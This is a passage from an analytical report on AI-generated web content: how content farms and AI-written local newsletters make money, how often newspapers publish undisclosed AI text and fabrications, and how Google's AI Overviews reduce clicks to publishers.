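At $8 per thousand visits, the $2.24 slideshow pays for itself after 280 visits. If its operators buy those visits, each click must cost less than 0.8 cents for them to make a profit. Visitors from search engines are free, so a farm that relies on search does better with many pages that each attract a few people. He and Govindan found 18 sites that sent their advertising income to the same account and had together published more than 290,000 posts. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, under the name of an invented author with an AI-generated portrait. If every post drew one visit a week, the owner would earn about $120,000 a year at the same rate.

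Other farms sell links. A group of 32 nearly identical sites described by He and Govindan had no ads and linked to customers of SAPE, a Russian network that charges sites for links that may improve their search ranking. AI-written sites seldom try to build a regular readership. Only 3.1 percent had links for subscriptions or donations, compared with 8.6 percent of the other sites.

Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, published DoubleVerify's count of monthly ad requests, which pages send when they have an ad slot to fill. Requests from low-quality AI sites rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. In the year to the second quarter, the number of these sites more than quintupled while visits to them quadrupled, so the average site got fewer visits than a year earlier. Some of the growth may come from DoubleVerify getting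 better at finding these sites. The sums are small so far. If every request in September had led to a sale at $1 per thousand, advertisers would have paid $834,000, and many requests go unfilled.

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, keeps a separate list of AI content farms that publish news and information. The list includes sites run for propaganda as well as for advertising money. In *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues gave the total as 3,006 on March 17, 2026, the latest published count. The Decoder reported that the total had doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. That rate would add at least 3,600 sites in a year, more than twice the previous year's increase, but some of the faster growth may reflect better detection, since NewsGuard had just begun using Pangram to find the sites automatically.

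### Who reads the pages

Researchers look at search results and chatbot citations because nobody has published a count of how many people read AI-written pages. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* uses the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms, collected in June 2025. AI generated 14 percent of the articles on those pages and 7 percent of the articles ranked first. Human-written articles tended to rank higher than AI-generated ones for the same search term.

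Surfer's AI detector, which Graphite used for this study, wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of human-written articles as AI-written in a separate test. If it was wrong equally often here, the true shares would be lower, at about 10 percent of all results and 3 percent of first-place results.

Graphite compares the 14 percent with the half of new articles that AI writes, but search results also include many older pages. Going by the growth rates of Visokay and colleagues, about 20 percent of all English-only pages contained AI text in June 2025, so AI articles were underrepresented in the results, but much less than Graphite's comparison suggests. They were rarest where people want first-hand knowledge. Only 4.5 percent of food results and 4.7 percent of news results were almost entirely AI, compared with 14.1 percent for productivity tips.

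Microsoft's search engine Bing seems to filter AI-written sites less strictly. The researchers He and Govindan sent it 10,000 how-to questions in 2025, and 13.6 percent of the sites they could classify were mostly AI-written. Those sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for the others. For 44 percent of the questions, at least one of the top ten results led to an AI-written site. The two studies used different questions and detectors, so they can't establish which search engine filters better.

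Chatbots also cite AI-written pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four chatbots and ran the sources they could retrieve through the AI detector Pangram. It classified about 16 percent as AI-generated. The share was 27.8 percent for Microsoft's Copilot, 14.7 for Google's Gemini, 9.4 for Perplexity and 7.3 for ChatGPT. These are probably underestimates, because Pangram had missed 31 percent of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. Nearly all the AI sources came from outside the 25 most-cited sites, so a page with no reputation can still reach readers by answering an obscure question.

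Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced a rule against "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than help users. The rule applies to pages written by people as well as by AI, and it doesn't forbid useful AI-written pages. In its guidance on generative AI, Google warns that producing many pages without adding value may count as a violation. Google says its spam policies now also cover attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search results.

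The rule is hard to apply because it depends on the publisher's purpose, which Google has to guess from the pages. A plumber with 40 AI-written pages about 40 nearby towns might be trying to inform customers, game the rankings, or both. The penalty affects only Google's own results, so it does nothing about a content farm that buys its visitors elsewhere.

### Is the web becoming more uniform?

Pages that few people open can still change what the web offers, and many people fear they already have. Dolezal and colleagues asked 853 American adults about six of these fears, and a majority agreed with each one. They then tested each fear on their sample of new pages by checking whether a measure of it correlated with the share of AI text from month to month. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

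| Feared effect of more AI text | Correlation with AI share | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas become less varied | 0.47 | Yes |
| Writing becomes more cheerful | 0.56 | Yes |
| More factual errors | −0.19 | No |
| Fewer links to outside sources | −0.12 (negative means fewer links) | No |
| Longer texts that tell readers less | −0.02 | No |
| Writing styles become alike | 0.24 | No |

The researchers used a model to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar the texts were. AI pages were 33 percent more similar to one another than human pages, but both groups were very diverse, with an average similarity of 0.070 for AI pages and 0.053 for human pages on a scale where identical texts score 1. The difference in tone was larger. A program that classifies sentiment gave AI pages an average positive score of 0.70 and human pages 0.34, though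 it read only the first 500 characters, where a business is likely to introduce itself.

The two confirmed effects are plausible, but the monthly correlations are weak evidence for them. AI text increased steadily over those 33 months, so anything else that changed steadily would correlate with it too. The comparisons between AI and human pages are more convincing, although AI pages may cover different subjects, such as products for sale.

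The four negative results are even weaker evidence that the fears are wrong. With 33 months of data, a correlation must reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect on style. Its measure of style, the overlap in three-letter sequences between pages, is also crude. Bestvater and colleagues instead counted particular writing habits on pages published since ChatGPT's release. They found that em dashes were about twice as frequent in 2026 as in early 2023, and constructions such as "it's not just X, it's Y" were nearly three times as frequent. The 2023 figures come from the few pages published in the weeks after the release, so the exact increases are uncertain.

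Inaccuracy is people's strongest fear after uniform style. Dolezal and colleagues report 75 percent agreement, but their percentages for that question add up to 110, so at least one is wrong. To test whether the fear is justified, they had a model extract up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 paid fact-checkers looked for evidence. Only claims that reliable sources contradicted counted as errors. If a page made up a detail about a local business that no source mentioned, the claim would have been marked as lacking evidence. The test shows no surge of easily disproved claims, but it would miss many of the inventions language models are known for.

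## AI in local newsletters and newspapers

Few content farms try to win regular readers, but some people who publish with AI do. Local news is an obvious place to find them because so many towns have lost their paper. The remaining newspapers can use the same tools. Both the new ventures and the old papers need someone to find out what happened in town, and they differ mainly in who pays for that reporting.

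### One man and 355 newsletters

In January 2025 Andrew Deck, a reporter at Nieman Lab, traced Good Day Fort Collins, Daily Bentonville and hundreds of similar e-mail newsletters to a single company, Good Daily. Its founder and only employee, a New York software developer named Matthew Henderson, said its newsletters served 355 towns. Deck (2025) later listed 337 of them, in 47 states, in *The nearly full list of Good Daily's AI-generated local newsletters*.

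Good Daily automated nearly all of its work. According to Deck's first article, excerpted in KUNC's *Two Colorado cities are targets of AI-generated newsletters from NYC* (2025), automated agents searched each town's local news, chose stories, summarised them with a language model, approved the copy, laid out the newsletter and published it with links to the originals. Henderson sold advertising and asked readers for $5 a month or $50 a year. Because Good Daily did no reporting, it depended on each town's remaining newsrooms, most often local broadcasters, and it could compete with them for advertisers.

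The newsletters did not disclose that a model wrote the summaries, and every edition had the same seven testimonials from supposed local residents. Deck told Blum, in *Reporter exposes network of AI-generated ‘local’ newsletters*, that nobody interviewed for the story could remember signing up. Henderson suggested, without evidence, that relatives might have signed them up. In about half the towns, readers could vote for a local charity to receive 10 percent of the newsletter's advertising profits, and some charities urged supporters to subscribe and vote. Some winners Deck contacted had never heard of the prize, and Henderson said the profits in any one town would be very small.

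A separate investigation by Limestone Post, a magazine in Bloomington, Indiana, found that Good Daily's figures were also unreliable. A summary of an ordinary story about safe streets showed more than 4,000 likes and 833 comments, although neither the newsletter nor the student paper that wrote the story let readers like or comment. Good Daily told advertisers it had 13,500 subscribers in Indiana without making clear that only 1,500 were in Bloomington.

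Henderson argued that the newsletters helped local publishers by sending them readers. Rodney Gibbs of the National Trust for Local News, whose Colorado papers Good Daily often summarised, called that claim "horseshit". Two Bloomington publishers told Limestone Post they had seen no change in their traffic, but this is weak evidence against Henderson's claim, because a gain from such a small newsletter would be hard to notice. If a tenth of the Bloomington newsletter's 1,500 subscribers clicked one link a day, spread evenly over the town's seven news outlets, each outlet would gain about 21 visits a day. Good Daily also routed clicks through its own tracking service in a way that hid their origin, so publishers could not count them.

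Some readers still found the newsletters useful. One Fort Collins resident wrote on Reddit, "I haven't unsubscribed yet because it's the only local news I get." Limestone Post's writer conceded that no other Bloomington outlet offered a daily summary of all the local news. By early 2025, Good Daily was also inviting readers to submit job ads and property listings, the kind of advertising that had once paid for local reporters.

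### What the newsletters earn

In mid-2025 6AM City, a newsletter company from Greenville, South Carolina, bought Good Daily and made Henderson its vice president of engineering. It announced that the purchase added more than 500,000 subscribers, or roughly 1,400 per newsletter. According to a trade report carried by Caribbean Focus, 6AM City did not disclose the price and planned to drop crime and politics from the newsletters, as it did in its other cities. The company would use AI to start newsletters in new towns and hire full-time staff once a newsletter had a few thousand dollars in revenue and 5,000 to 10,000 subscribers, far more than the Good Daily average.

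News Machines reported that 6AM City employed about three and a half people per city and spent $250,000 to $300,000 on each city in its first year. According to Fernandez's *400 newsletters, zero staff*, an AI edition costs less than a dollar a day. At that price, 400 editions cost less than $146,000 a year, about half of what 6AM City spent to open in one city. The dollar a day probably leaves out advertising for subscribers and the salaries of the people who maintain the software.

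Fernandez reports that 6AM City made a profit in the first quarter of 2026, after leaving some markets, cutting staff and relying more on AI. Its 2025 revenue was more than $9.5 million, and it expected a profit margin of 10 to 20 percent for 2026. Fernandez has an interest in the story, as a seller of newsletter services that rely on AI. The figures combine the AI editions with those in cities that have editors, which probably brought in most of the revenue.

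When 6AM City bought Good Daily, a media analyst wondered whether the company would still hire people if the newsletters could make money without them. 6AM City has since cut staff, which suggests that hiring is not a priority.

Patch, an older network of local news sites, also sends AI-compiled newsletters. Its head told Columbia Journalism Review that readers complain several times a week about stories from the wrong Springfield, but that only two news outlets in the country have opted out.

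A similar business exists in podcasting. In 2025 the start-up Inception Point AI told the *Hollywood Reporter* that it made about 3,000 episodes a week for a dollar or less each, and that an episode paid for itself with 20 listeners. At a dollar an episode, the company's claim implies revenue of $50 per thousand listeners, which is possible for a programme with several ads but well above the $10 or so that a web page might earn.

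### A town paper for $299 a month

Paul Allen, who co-founded the genealogy company Ancestry.com, set up Citizen Portal in 2023 to collect transcripts of public meetings and turn them into short AI summaries. Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news* describes Daily News, which Allen opened in October 2026 to let anyone start a town paper with articles drawn from that material rather than from other people's reporting. By early December it had 45 papers, 11 of which had no local editor and said so on the site.

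Editors pay Daily News at least $299 a month, and once subscriptions have covered the fee, the company takes half of any further revenue. If readers paid $5 a month, an editor would need 60 subscribers to break even and about 460 to earn $1,000 a month. In a town of 20,000 people, that is roughly one household in 17. One editor, a part-time lawyer in San Jose, spends four to six hours a day on three papers, so the job still takes a lot of work even when a model writes the articles.

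Daily News can give residents news that no other outlet has published, because few papers can still send a reporter to every meeting. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Rise of AI Local News* (2025) reports that a similar start-up in Maine was well received. Its founders wanted to follow their town council but had no time to watch the recordings. But a model working from transcripts cannot ask the mayor why a contract went to a particular company, and some of the towns where Daily News is recruiting already have reporters who can.

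Hutchins (2026), in *AI ‘newsroom’ coming to your town in Colorado?*, found that the company was looking for an editor in Aurora, which has a community-owned weekly, and in Ouray, home of the Ouray County Plaindealer. Tim Regan-Porter, who runs the Colorado Press Association, thinks a clearly labelled digest of meetings could help a town with very little coverage, but fears it would make people less willing to pay for the reporting the town would still lack. Allen has offered not to compete with local papers that pay for the technology. Erin McIntyre, co-owner of the Plaindealer, does not see how a serious news outlet could accept.

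### AI text in 1,500 newspapers

Established newspapers use AI more than their readers are likely to realise. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Jenna Russell and colleagues used the AI detector Pangram to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram classified 5.2 percent as AI-generated and another 4 percent as a mixture of human and AI writing. For comparison, the researchers also collected opinion articles from three national papers, the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*.

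| Articles published in summer 2025 | Partly or wholly AI text |
|---|---|
| All newspapers in the sample | 9.1% |
| Papers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Papers with a smaller circulation | 9.3% |
| Articles in English | 8.0% |
| Articles in other languages, mostly Spanish | 31.0% |
| The three national papers, news | 0.7% |
| The three national papers, opinion | 4.6% |

The sample leaves out print-only papers and most sites without a news feed, and the circulation figures, mostly from 2019, cover only about half the papers. Machine translation does not seem to explain the high share of flagged articles in other languages, because Pangram was less likely to flag 300 English articles after a model translated them.

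Policy seems to matter as well as size. The chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media had rates of AI use above 15 percent, while Hearst's papers and the *Washington Post*'s owner, Nash Holdings, had rates below 1 percent. At the national papers, AI text came mostly from guest writers such as politicians, executives and scientists, and the rate for regular columnists was below 0.5 percent. The share of opinion articles that Pangram flagged for AI use rose from 0.1 percent in 2022 to 3.4 percent in 2025, and most of the flagged articles were mixtures of human and AI text.

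Weather had the highest rate of any subject, at 27.7 percent, followed by science and technology at 16.1 and health at 11.7. Crime and war were at about 5 and 4 percent. Some of the weather figure may reflect older software that fills forecasts into a template. In *Echoes of Automation*, Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran three detectors on more than 40,000 articles from 2020 to 2024 and found that some of the flagged broadcast and radio items were templates of this kind. They also report a tenfold rise in fully AI-written articles at local outlets after ChatGPT's release. But nearly all the articles flagged before the release must have been false alarms or templates, so the tenfold figure is a poor measure of how common AI writing had become.

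Russell and colleagues then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI use, and two had banned it. Readers of the advice column Dear Annie were getting AI-written replies to their personal problems. One site in the sample, Argonaut, seemed to be entirely AI-generated, including its reporters.

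### The cost of not checking

The same researchers checked 100 articles that Pangram had classified as AI-generated and 100 it had classified as human. They found at least one invented or false claim in 41 of the AI articles and 5 of the human ones. Typical errors were made-up quotations and wrong statistics or dates. The whole sample had 17 times as many human-written articles as AI-generated ones, so those rates would imply about 8,500 human-written articles with such a claim and about 4,000 AI-generated ones. The human figure is very rough, since the true rate could easily be 2 or 11 percent. Still, AI appears to have added many errors relative to the few articles it wrote.

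Several newspapers have been publicly embarrassed by material that AI made up. In August 2024 a reporter at the Cody Enterprise in Wyoming resigned after a journalist from a rival paper noticed AI-generated quotations, including some falsely attributed to the state's governor. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer published a summer reading list on which 10 of the 15 books did not exist. A freelancer had used AI to compile it for a supplement from King Features, which belongs to Hearst. A company that keeps AI text out of its own newspapers can therefore still sell it to others. The Sun-Times had lost about a fifth of its staff to buyouts that spring, and none of its editors had checked the supplement.

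In August 2025, Wired and Business Insider took down essays by a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard after it emerged that the author was probably invented and the articles AI-written. Wired admitted that it had not properly fact-checked its essay. In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article containing quotes that an AI tool had made up and attributed to a real software developer.

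Basic checks would have caught most of these. Looking up 15 book titles takes a few minutes, as does calling someone to confirm a quotation. Newsrooms skipped the checks because they trusted the writer or no longer had anyone to do them. Fluent copy with plausible quotations used to be some evidence that a freelancer had done the work. Now that a model can produce it in seconds, editors have to spend more time on every unknown contributor, and honest newcomers will find it harder to get published.

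### Drafting from reporters' notes

A draft is easier to check when the person who gathered the facts also reads it. In a February 2026 column, Chris Quinn, the editor of Cleveland's Plain Dealer, explained that reporters covering some of the counties around the city no longer wrote their own stories. They gave their material to a specialist who used AI to draft the stories, and then editors and the reporters checked the drafts. Quinn wrote the column after a student withdrew from consideration for a reporting job because of this arrangement.

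Quinn did this because it freed reporters for about a day a week to meet people and gather news. If they had been spending four days reporting and one writing, they could do a quarter more reporting for the same salary. Many journalists objected that writing is part of reporting, because people often discover what they failed to ask only when they try to put the story in order. They also worried about how young reporters would learn to write.

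The critics are probably right about investigations and complicated disputes, where a smooth draft can hide a gap in the evidence. Less is lost in a routine account of a zoning meeting, particularly if the meeting would otherwise go uncovered. Whether the freed day goes into reporting depends on the employer, and so far the evidence that it does is Quinn's own account. The Plain Dealer belongs to Advance Publications, whose papers used AI in 81 percent of their weather articles in 2025.

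### Fewer staff, but for which reason?

In a Reuters Institute survey of about 280 news executives, published in January 2026, around two-thirds said AI had not led to any job cuts at their companies so far, and about one in six reported slight cuts. Executives have reasons to play down such cuts to a research institute and to play them up to investors, so their claims to either audience warrant some skepticism.

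Some of the largest recent cuts followed a loss of readers or income. The *Washington Post* eliminated about a third of its staff in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Washington Post implements mass layoffs* (2026). Its leaders cited sustained losses, falling subscriptions and a drop of nearly 50 percent in visits from search over three years, which they blamed partly on AI, according to EMARKETER's *The Washington Post lays off 30% as AI erodes search traffic*. Press Gazette reported that GRV Media, a British sports publisher, shrank from about 156 people to 94 in a few months and closed around 12 websites, which it blamed on falling traffic from Google. AI may have caused these job losses by changing how readers find news, but neither publisher said that AI was now doing the eliminated jobs.

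Other companies did link job cuts to automation. The broadcaster E.W. Scripps eliminated 432 positions and 126 vacancies in 2026, about 12 percent of its workforce, and described its future as an "AI-powered broadcast journalism company", according to TheWrap's *E.W. Scripps to Become an ‘AI-Powered Broadcast Journalism Company’ After Sweeping Layoffs*. Business Insider cut 21 percent of its staff in 2025 as it went "all in on AI", according to PR Daily's *Business Insider goes ‘all in on AI’*. But its chief executive also blamed the company's dependence on web traffic.

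Gannett, the largest American newspaper chain, named AI-driven automation as one way to save $100 million. Poynter (2025) reported that the plan also included closing two of Gannett's largest printing plants and delivering some papers by mail, after quarterly revenue had fallen by 8.6 percent. Gannett would have had to cut costs even without AI, so it is unclear from the announcement how many jobs AI replaced.

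The Associated Press offered buyouts to some of its newspaper journalists in April 2026 while earning more from technology companies, according to Fortune's *Associated Press starts offering buyouts to newspaper journalists amid wider AI transformation* (2026). Axios, in an announcement listed by Mediagazer, promised local coverage in nine more communities in 2026 and additional reporters in Colorado, Arizona, Florida and Ohio. Because Axios is expanding in partnership with OpenAI, these jobs don't prove that a newsroom can pay for more reporters with its savings from AI.

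## Google's AI Overviews and visits to publishers

Several of the publishers that cut jobs in 2025 and 2026 blamed Google for sending them fewer readers. For two decades they had relied on an informal exchange in which they let Google copy their articles into its search index for free and Google sent them visitors. Each visitor brought in a little advertising money, and some later returned directly or subscribed. Google made money from the ads beside the results.

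AI Overviews change that exchange by answering some searches on Google's own results page. A language model writes a short answer based on pages that Google has retrieved, and the answer usually appears above all the links. It names its sources, so people can click through for more, but those who only wanted a simple fact, such as how long to boil an egg, don't need to. Google made AI Overviews part of ordinary search in the United States in May 2024 and extended them to more than 100 countries by early 2025.

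Publishers were not certain to lose visitors because of AI Overviews. They had also complained about Google News, which lists headlines from many papers, but Spanish news sites lost visitors when it closed in Spain. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, cite that episode but explain that it may be a poor guide to the effect of AI Overviews, because a list of headlines sends people to the articles, whereas a written answer can replace an article.

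### Hiding the Overviews

Comparing visits before and after May 2024 cannot isolate the effect of AI Overviews, because the news, Google's ranking rules and its rivals also changed. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. In January 2026 they recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and install a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks.

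The extension assigned the 1,065 people who qualified to three groups. For 396 of them, Google looked the same. For 374, the extension removed any Overview before it appeared and moved the other results up to fill the gap. The remaining 295 got AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search page, for every search. The researchers tracked everyone's browsing for two weeks. More than 95 percent of people in the first two groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

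Google prepared an Overview for about 42 percent of searches. The extension could detect when it had hidden one, so the researchers could compare those searches with searches that showed an Overview.

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an Overview** | | |
| Clicks on unpaid links, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on ads, per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |
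| **Searches that did not** | | |
| Clicks on unpaid links, per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |
| Clicks on ads, per search | 0.05 | 0.06 |

An Overview reduced clicks on unpaid ("organic") links by 38 percent. The lower half of the table is a check on the method. It covers searches where the extension did nothing, and there the two groups behaved almost identically.

In the first draft, from April, clicks fell 38 percent. In a June revision they fell 39.8 percent, from 0.62 to 0.37, according to PPC Land, a trade site on search advertising. The researchers also let some participants continue after the two weeks, with the groups swapped. Those who started seeing Overviews clicked less, and those who stopped seeing them clicked more, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*.

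Of every 100 searches, 42 trigger an Overview, and each Overview reduces clicks to websites by about 0.23 on average, a total loss of about 10 clicks. Without Overviews, the same searches would have produced roughly 63 clicks, so websites lose about a sixth of their visits from Google's unpaid links. Counting clicks per person gives a somewhat smaller loss of about 8 per 100 searches. Over the two weeks, a typical participant searched 98 times, and people with Overviews hidden made 7.6 more clicks on the affected searches. The hidden group happened to search slightly less, which explains most of the difference between the two estimates.

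Nearly all of the effect came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google placed more than four in five of them. Hiding those Overviews raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while hiding Overviews lower on the page made no difference. The first ordinary result gained the most, going from 0.12 clicks to 0.23. However, Google chooses the position, and it may put Overviews lower on searches where it expects people to want a website. Moving Overviews down the page might therefore bring back fewer visits than one would expect from these results.

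### What the experiment shows about readers

People with Overviews did not search more often than people without them. Both groups gave similar ratings, about 4 out of 5, for their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it. Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews divert visits from publishers without measurably improving search.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is much stronger than the evidence for the second. The survey asked people to rate Google in general, and hardly anyone had noticed that something was missing. Overviews could save people ten seconds on every third search, a worthwhile benefit, without changing their ratings on a five-point scale. Participants who saw Overviews reported the same satisfaction after opening fewer pages, which some of them might consider an improvement.

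The third group had a clearly worse experience. Those who stayed in AI Mode rated their satisfaction at 2.9 and made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the group using ordinary Google. Many uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, so these figures cover only the people who tolerated AI Mode. The researchers treat the figures as exploratory.

The sample was also limited to people who take paid surveys and use one browser on a desktop computer, and they are not typical. The extension did not track their searches on phones, where an Overview fills more of the screen. The main comparison includes 770 people and covers every kind of website, from shops to forums. The researchers did not report separate results for news sites or what the lost visits were worth.

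The loss also depends on how often Overviews appear, which varies greatly with the kind of search. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending American searches in March and April 2026 and got an Overview for 13.7 percent. The share was 64.7 percent for searches phrased as questions and 9.5 percent for the rest, and it was lower on politically sensitive subjects. In the experiment, Search Engine Journal reports, Overviews appeared on 53 percent of searches for information but 15 percent of searches for a particular website. News sites that readers look up by name or find through breaking stories are therefore probably less exposed than those that readers find through how-to questions.

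### Browsing records and Wikipedia

An Overview's links could in principle make up for some of the lost clicks, but very few people use them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, uses the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults, a panel that resembles the population better than Prolific's volunteers do. Only about 1 percent of their visits to a page with an Overview led to a source that the Overview cited.

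Panel members clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits to search pages with an Overview, compared with 15 percent for pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16 percent for pages without one. Overviews appeared on 18 percent of searches, less than half the share in the experiment ten months later.

The Pew team could not randomise which searches showed an Overview, so the gap might reflect the kind of search that triggers one. The gap remained after they adjusted for the length and wording of searches. The experiment also suggests that the kind of search explains little of the gap. When the extension hid Overviews, people clicked nearly as often on searches that would have shown one (0.61 times per search) as on others (0.66).

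Pew's click rates are also low because its researchers counted a click only if the page appeared when they reran the searches on April 10 and 11. Some pages that people had opened in March must have dropped out of the results by then. The researchers also checked only the first three sources in each Overview. Agarwal and Sen estimate that links inside Overviews get about 8 percent of all clicks, which is more than Pew found but far too few to replace the rest. They therefore doubt that letting publishers opt out, as British regulators have proposed, would bring back many readers, since Google would still answer the question from someone else's page.

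Xu and colleagues found that at least half the pages that Overviews cited carried display advertising, so a lost visit often costs the publisher advertising revenue. Nearly 30 percent of the cited sites did not appear on the first page of ordinary results. Overviews give these sites some visibility, though it may be worth little if hardly anyone follows the link. The researchers also checked 98,020 separate claims in the summaries. They found that 4 percent conflicted with the cited pages, and they could find no support in those pages for another 7 percent.

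For some of its larger language editions, Wikipedia publishes how many visits each article gets from search engines, so researchers can track search traffic to one large site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared about 500,000 English articles with their German versions from December 2023 to December 2024. Google introduced Overviews in the United States halfway through that period but not yet in Germany.

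Before May 2024, the average English Wikipedia article in the sample had 4,222 visits a month from search. Afterwards it had 3,559, or 84.3 percent as many. The average German article went from 624 to 557, or 89.2 percent. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 0.945, so English articles lost about 5.5 percent of their search visits relative to German ones. A comparison with French articles gives 4.8 percent. The researchers estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million visits a month. Other papers still cite their earlier estimate of about 15 percent, which is out of date.

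The Wikipedia figure is much smaller than the experiment's 38 percent, but it covers all visits from search, including those from countries without Overviews, while the experiment's figure covers only searches with an Overview. About 40 percent of English Wikipedia's visits come from the United States. If Overviews changed only Americans' behaviour, Americans' visits must have fallen by about 13 percent, which is not far from the loss of a sixth that the experiment implies for all searches. Google had extended Overviews to some other countries by August 2024, so the actual fall in American visits was probably smaller.

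The Wikipedia result assumes that English and German traffic would otherwise have moved in parallel. It still holds if the two drifted apart by up to 40 percent of the largest shift before May 2024, but a larger drift could account for the result. By contrast, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study that found more comments and commenters on the discussion site Reddit after Overviews arrived. Google's summaries cite Reddit unusually often.

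### How much of the fall in news traffic is AI's doing

American visits to top news sites fell 30 percent, from a peak of about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026, according to estimates by the data firm Similarweb that Flynn and Fischer (2026) published in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*. These figures are presumably averages per site, since the fifty largest sites together get billions of visits a month.

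Starting the comparison in November 2024 exaggerates the decline, because people read far more news than usual during that month's presidential election, and August is a quiet month. A better test is to look at where the missing visits used to come from. Tobitt (2026), in *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third*, gives Similarweb totals for the fifty biggest news sites and the average share of their visits that came from search. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of how many visits came from search and how many did not.

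| Fifty biggest US news sites | July 2023 | July 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All visits | 4.0bn | 4.9bn | 3.1bn |
| Share from search | 31% | 32% | 30% |
| Visits from search | 1.24bn | 1.57bn | 0.93bn |
| Other visits | 2.76bn | 3.33bn | 2.17bn |

Between July 2024 and July 2026 the sites lost 1.8 billion monthly visits, of which only about 0.64 billion, a little over a third, had come from search. Most of the rest had come from people who typed in the address, opened a bookmark or followed a link on social media. July 2024 was also an unusually busy month for news, with an attempt on Donald Trump's life and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race. Total visits in July 2026 were 37 percent lower than in July 2024, but 22 percent lower than in July 2023. The table leaves out sites that shrank enough to drop out of the fifty biggest, so the real decline may be somewhat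 steeper.

The experiment allows a rough guess at how much of this decline Overviews caused. If they reduced news sites' visits from search by a sixth, the sites would have had about 1.11 billion such visits in July 2026 without them, instead of 0.93 billion. The difference of 0.18 billion is about a tenth of the fall since July 2024, or a fifth of the fall since July 2023. Even if every search that might lead to a news site had shown an Overview, and each Overview had reduced clicks by 39.8 percent, the loss would be about 0.61 billion, roughly a third of the fall since 2024. The real share could be anywhere between these figures, or below them if Google shows few Overviews for news.

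AI could also be reducing the other visits, which the experiment could not measure. Some people now ask a chatbot about the news instead of opening a news site. Others may never start regularly reading a paper they would once have found through Google. Referrals from generative AI made up only 0.4 percent of visits to the fifty sites in July 2026.

The timing suggests that visits to publishers fell for several reasons. Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that direct visits to 30 large news sites fell moderately before May 2024, while visits from search held steady. After that date both fell. This is consistent with Overviews reducing search visits, but Google also changed its ranking rules in August 2024, and the earlier fall in direct visits must have had another cause. Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*,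 argues that AI is not the root cause of publishers' problems and attributes them partly to their audiences. Individual sites had also been losing search visits for longer. Search visits to Business Insider fell by 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted by Claremont McKenna College, and Overviews existed for only the last of those three years.

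Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) gives figures from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for thousands of websites worldwide. Page views from Google Search fell by 34 percent between December 2024 and December 2025, both after the 2024 election. But average weekly page views from all sources were only 6 percent lower in 2025 than in 2024, which Axios considers normal for a year without a big election. Readers who came directly, through apps and e-mail, or from another page of the same site made up for part of the loss.

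Small publishers lost the largest share of their search visits. Over two years, these visits fell by 60 percent for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, 47 percent for medium-sized sites and 22 percent for sites with more than 100,000. Xu and colleagues mention two extreme cases. The music site Stereogum attributes the loss of 70 percent of its advertising income to Overviews, and the travel blog The Planet D closed after losing 90 percent of its traffic. Owners of such sites can see that they have lost visitors, but they cannot easily tell whether the cause is an Overview or a lower place in Google's rankings.

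### Google's reply

Google rejects most of this. When Pew published its first results in 2025, Google said the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reports, and told 9to5Google that it had "not observed significant drops in aggregate web traffic". Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, wrote that total organic clicks were "relatively stable year-over-year", according to Search Engine Roundtable, which noted that she shared no data. Similarweb, however, estimated that worldwide visits from search fell by about 15 percent in the year to June 2025.

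Google could be right that its total clicks to websites are stable even if the experiment is right that Overviews reduce clicks per search. Since Overviews cut clicks from about 63 to 53 per 100 searches, Google would send out as many visitors as before if people searched 19 percent more. Google says its AI features lead people to ask more questions. The experiment found no such increase, but it lasted only two weeks and its participants had already had Overviews for more than a year, so it could not detect a habit that had formed slowly. Even if the total were stable, newspapers could lose visitors if clicks had moved to Reddit or to shops. Google has the records that would settle these questions but has not published them.

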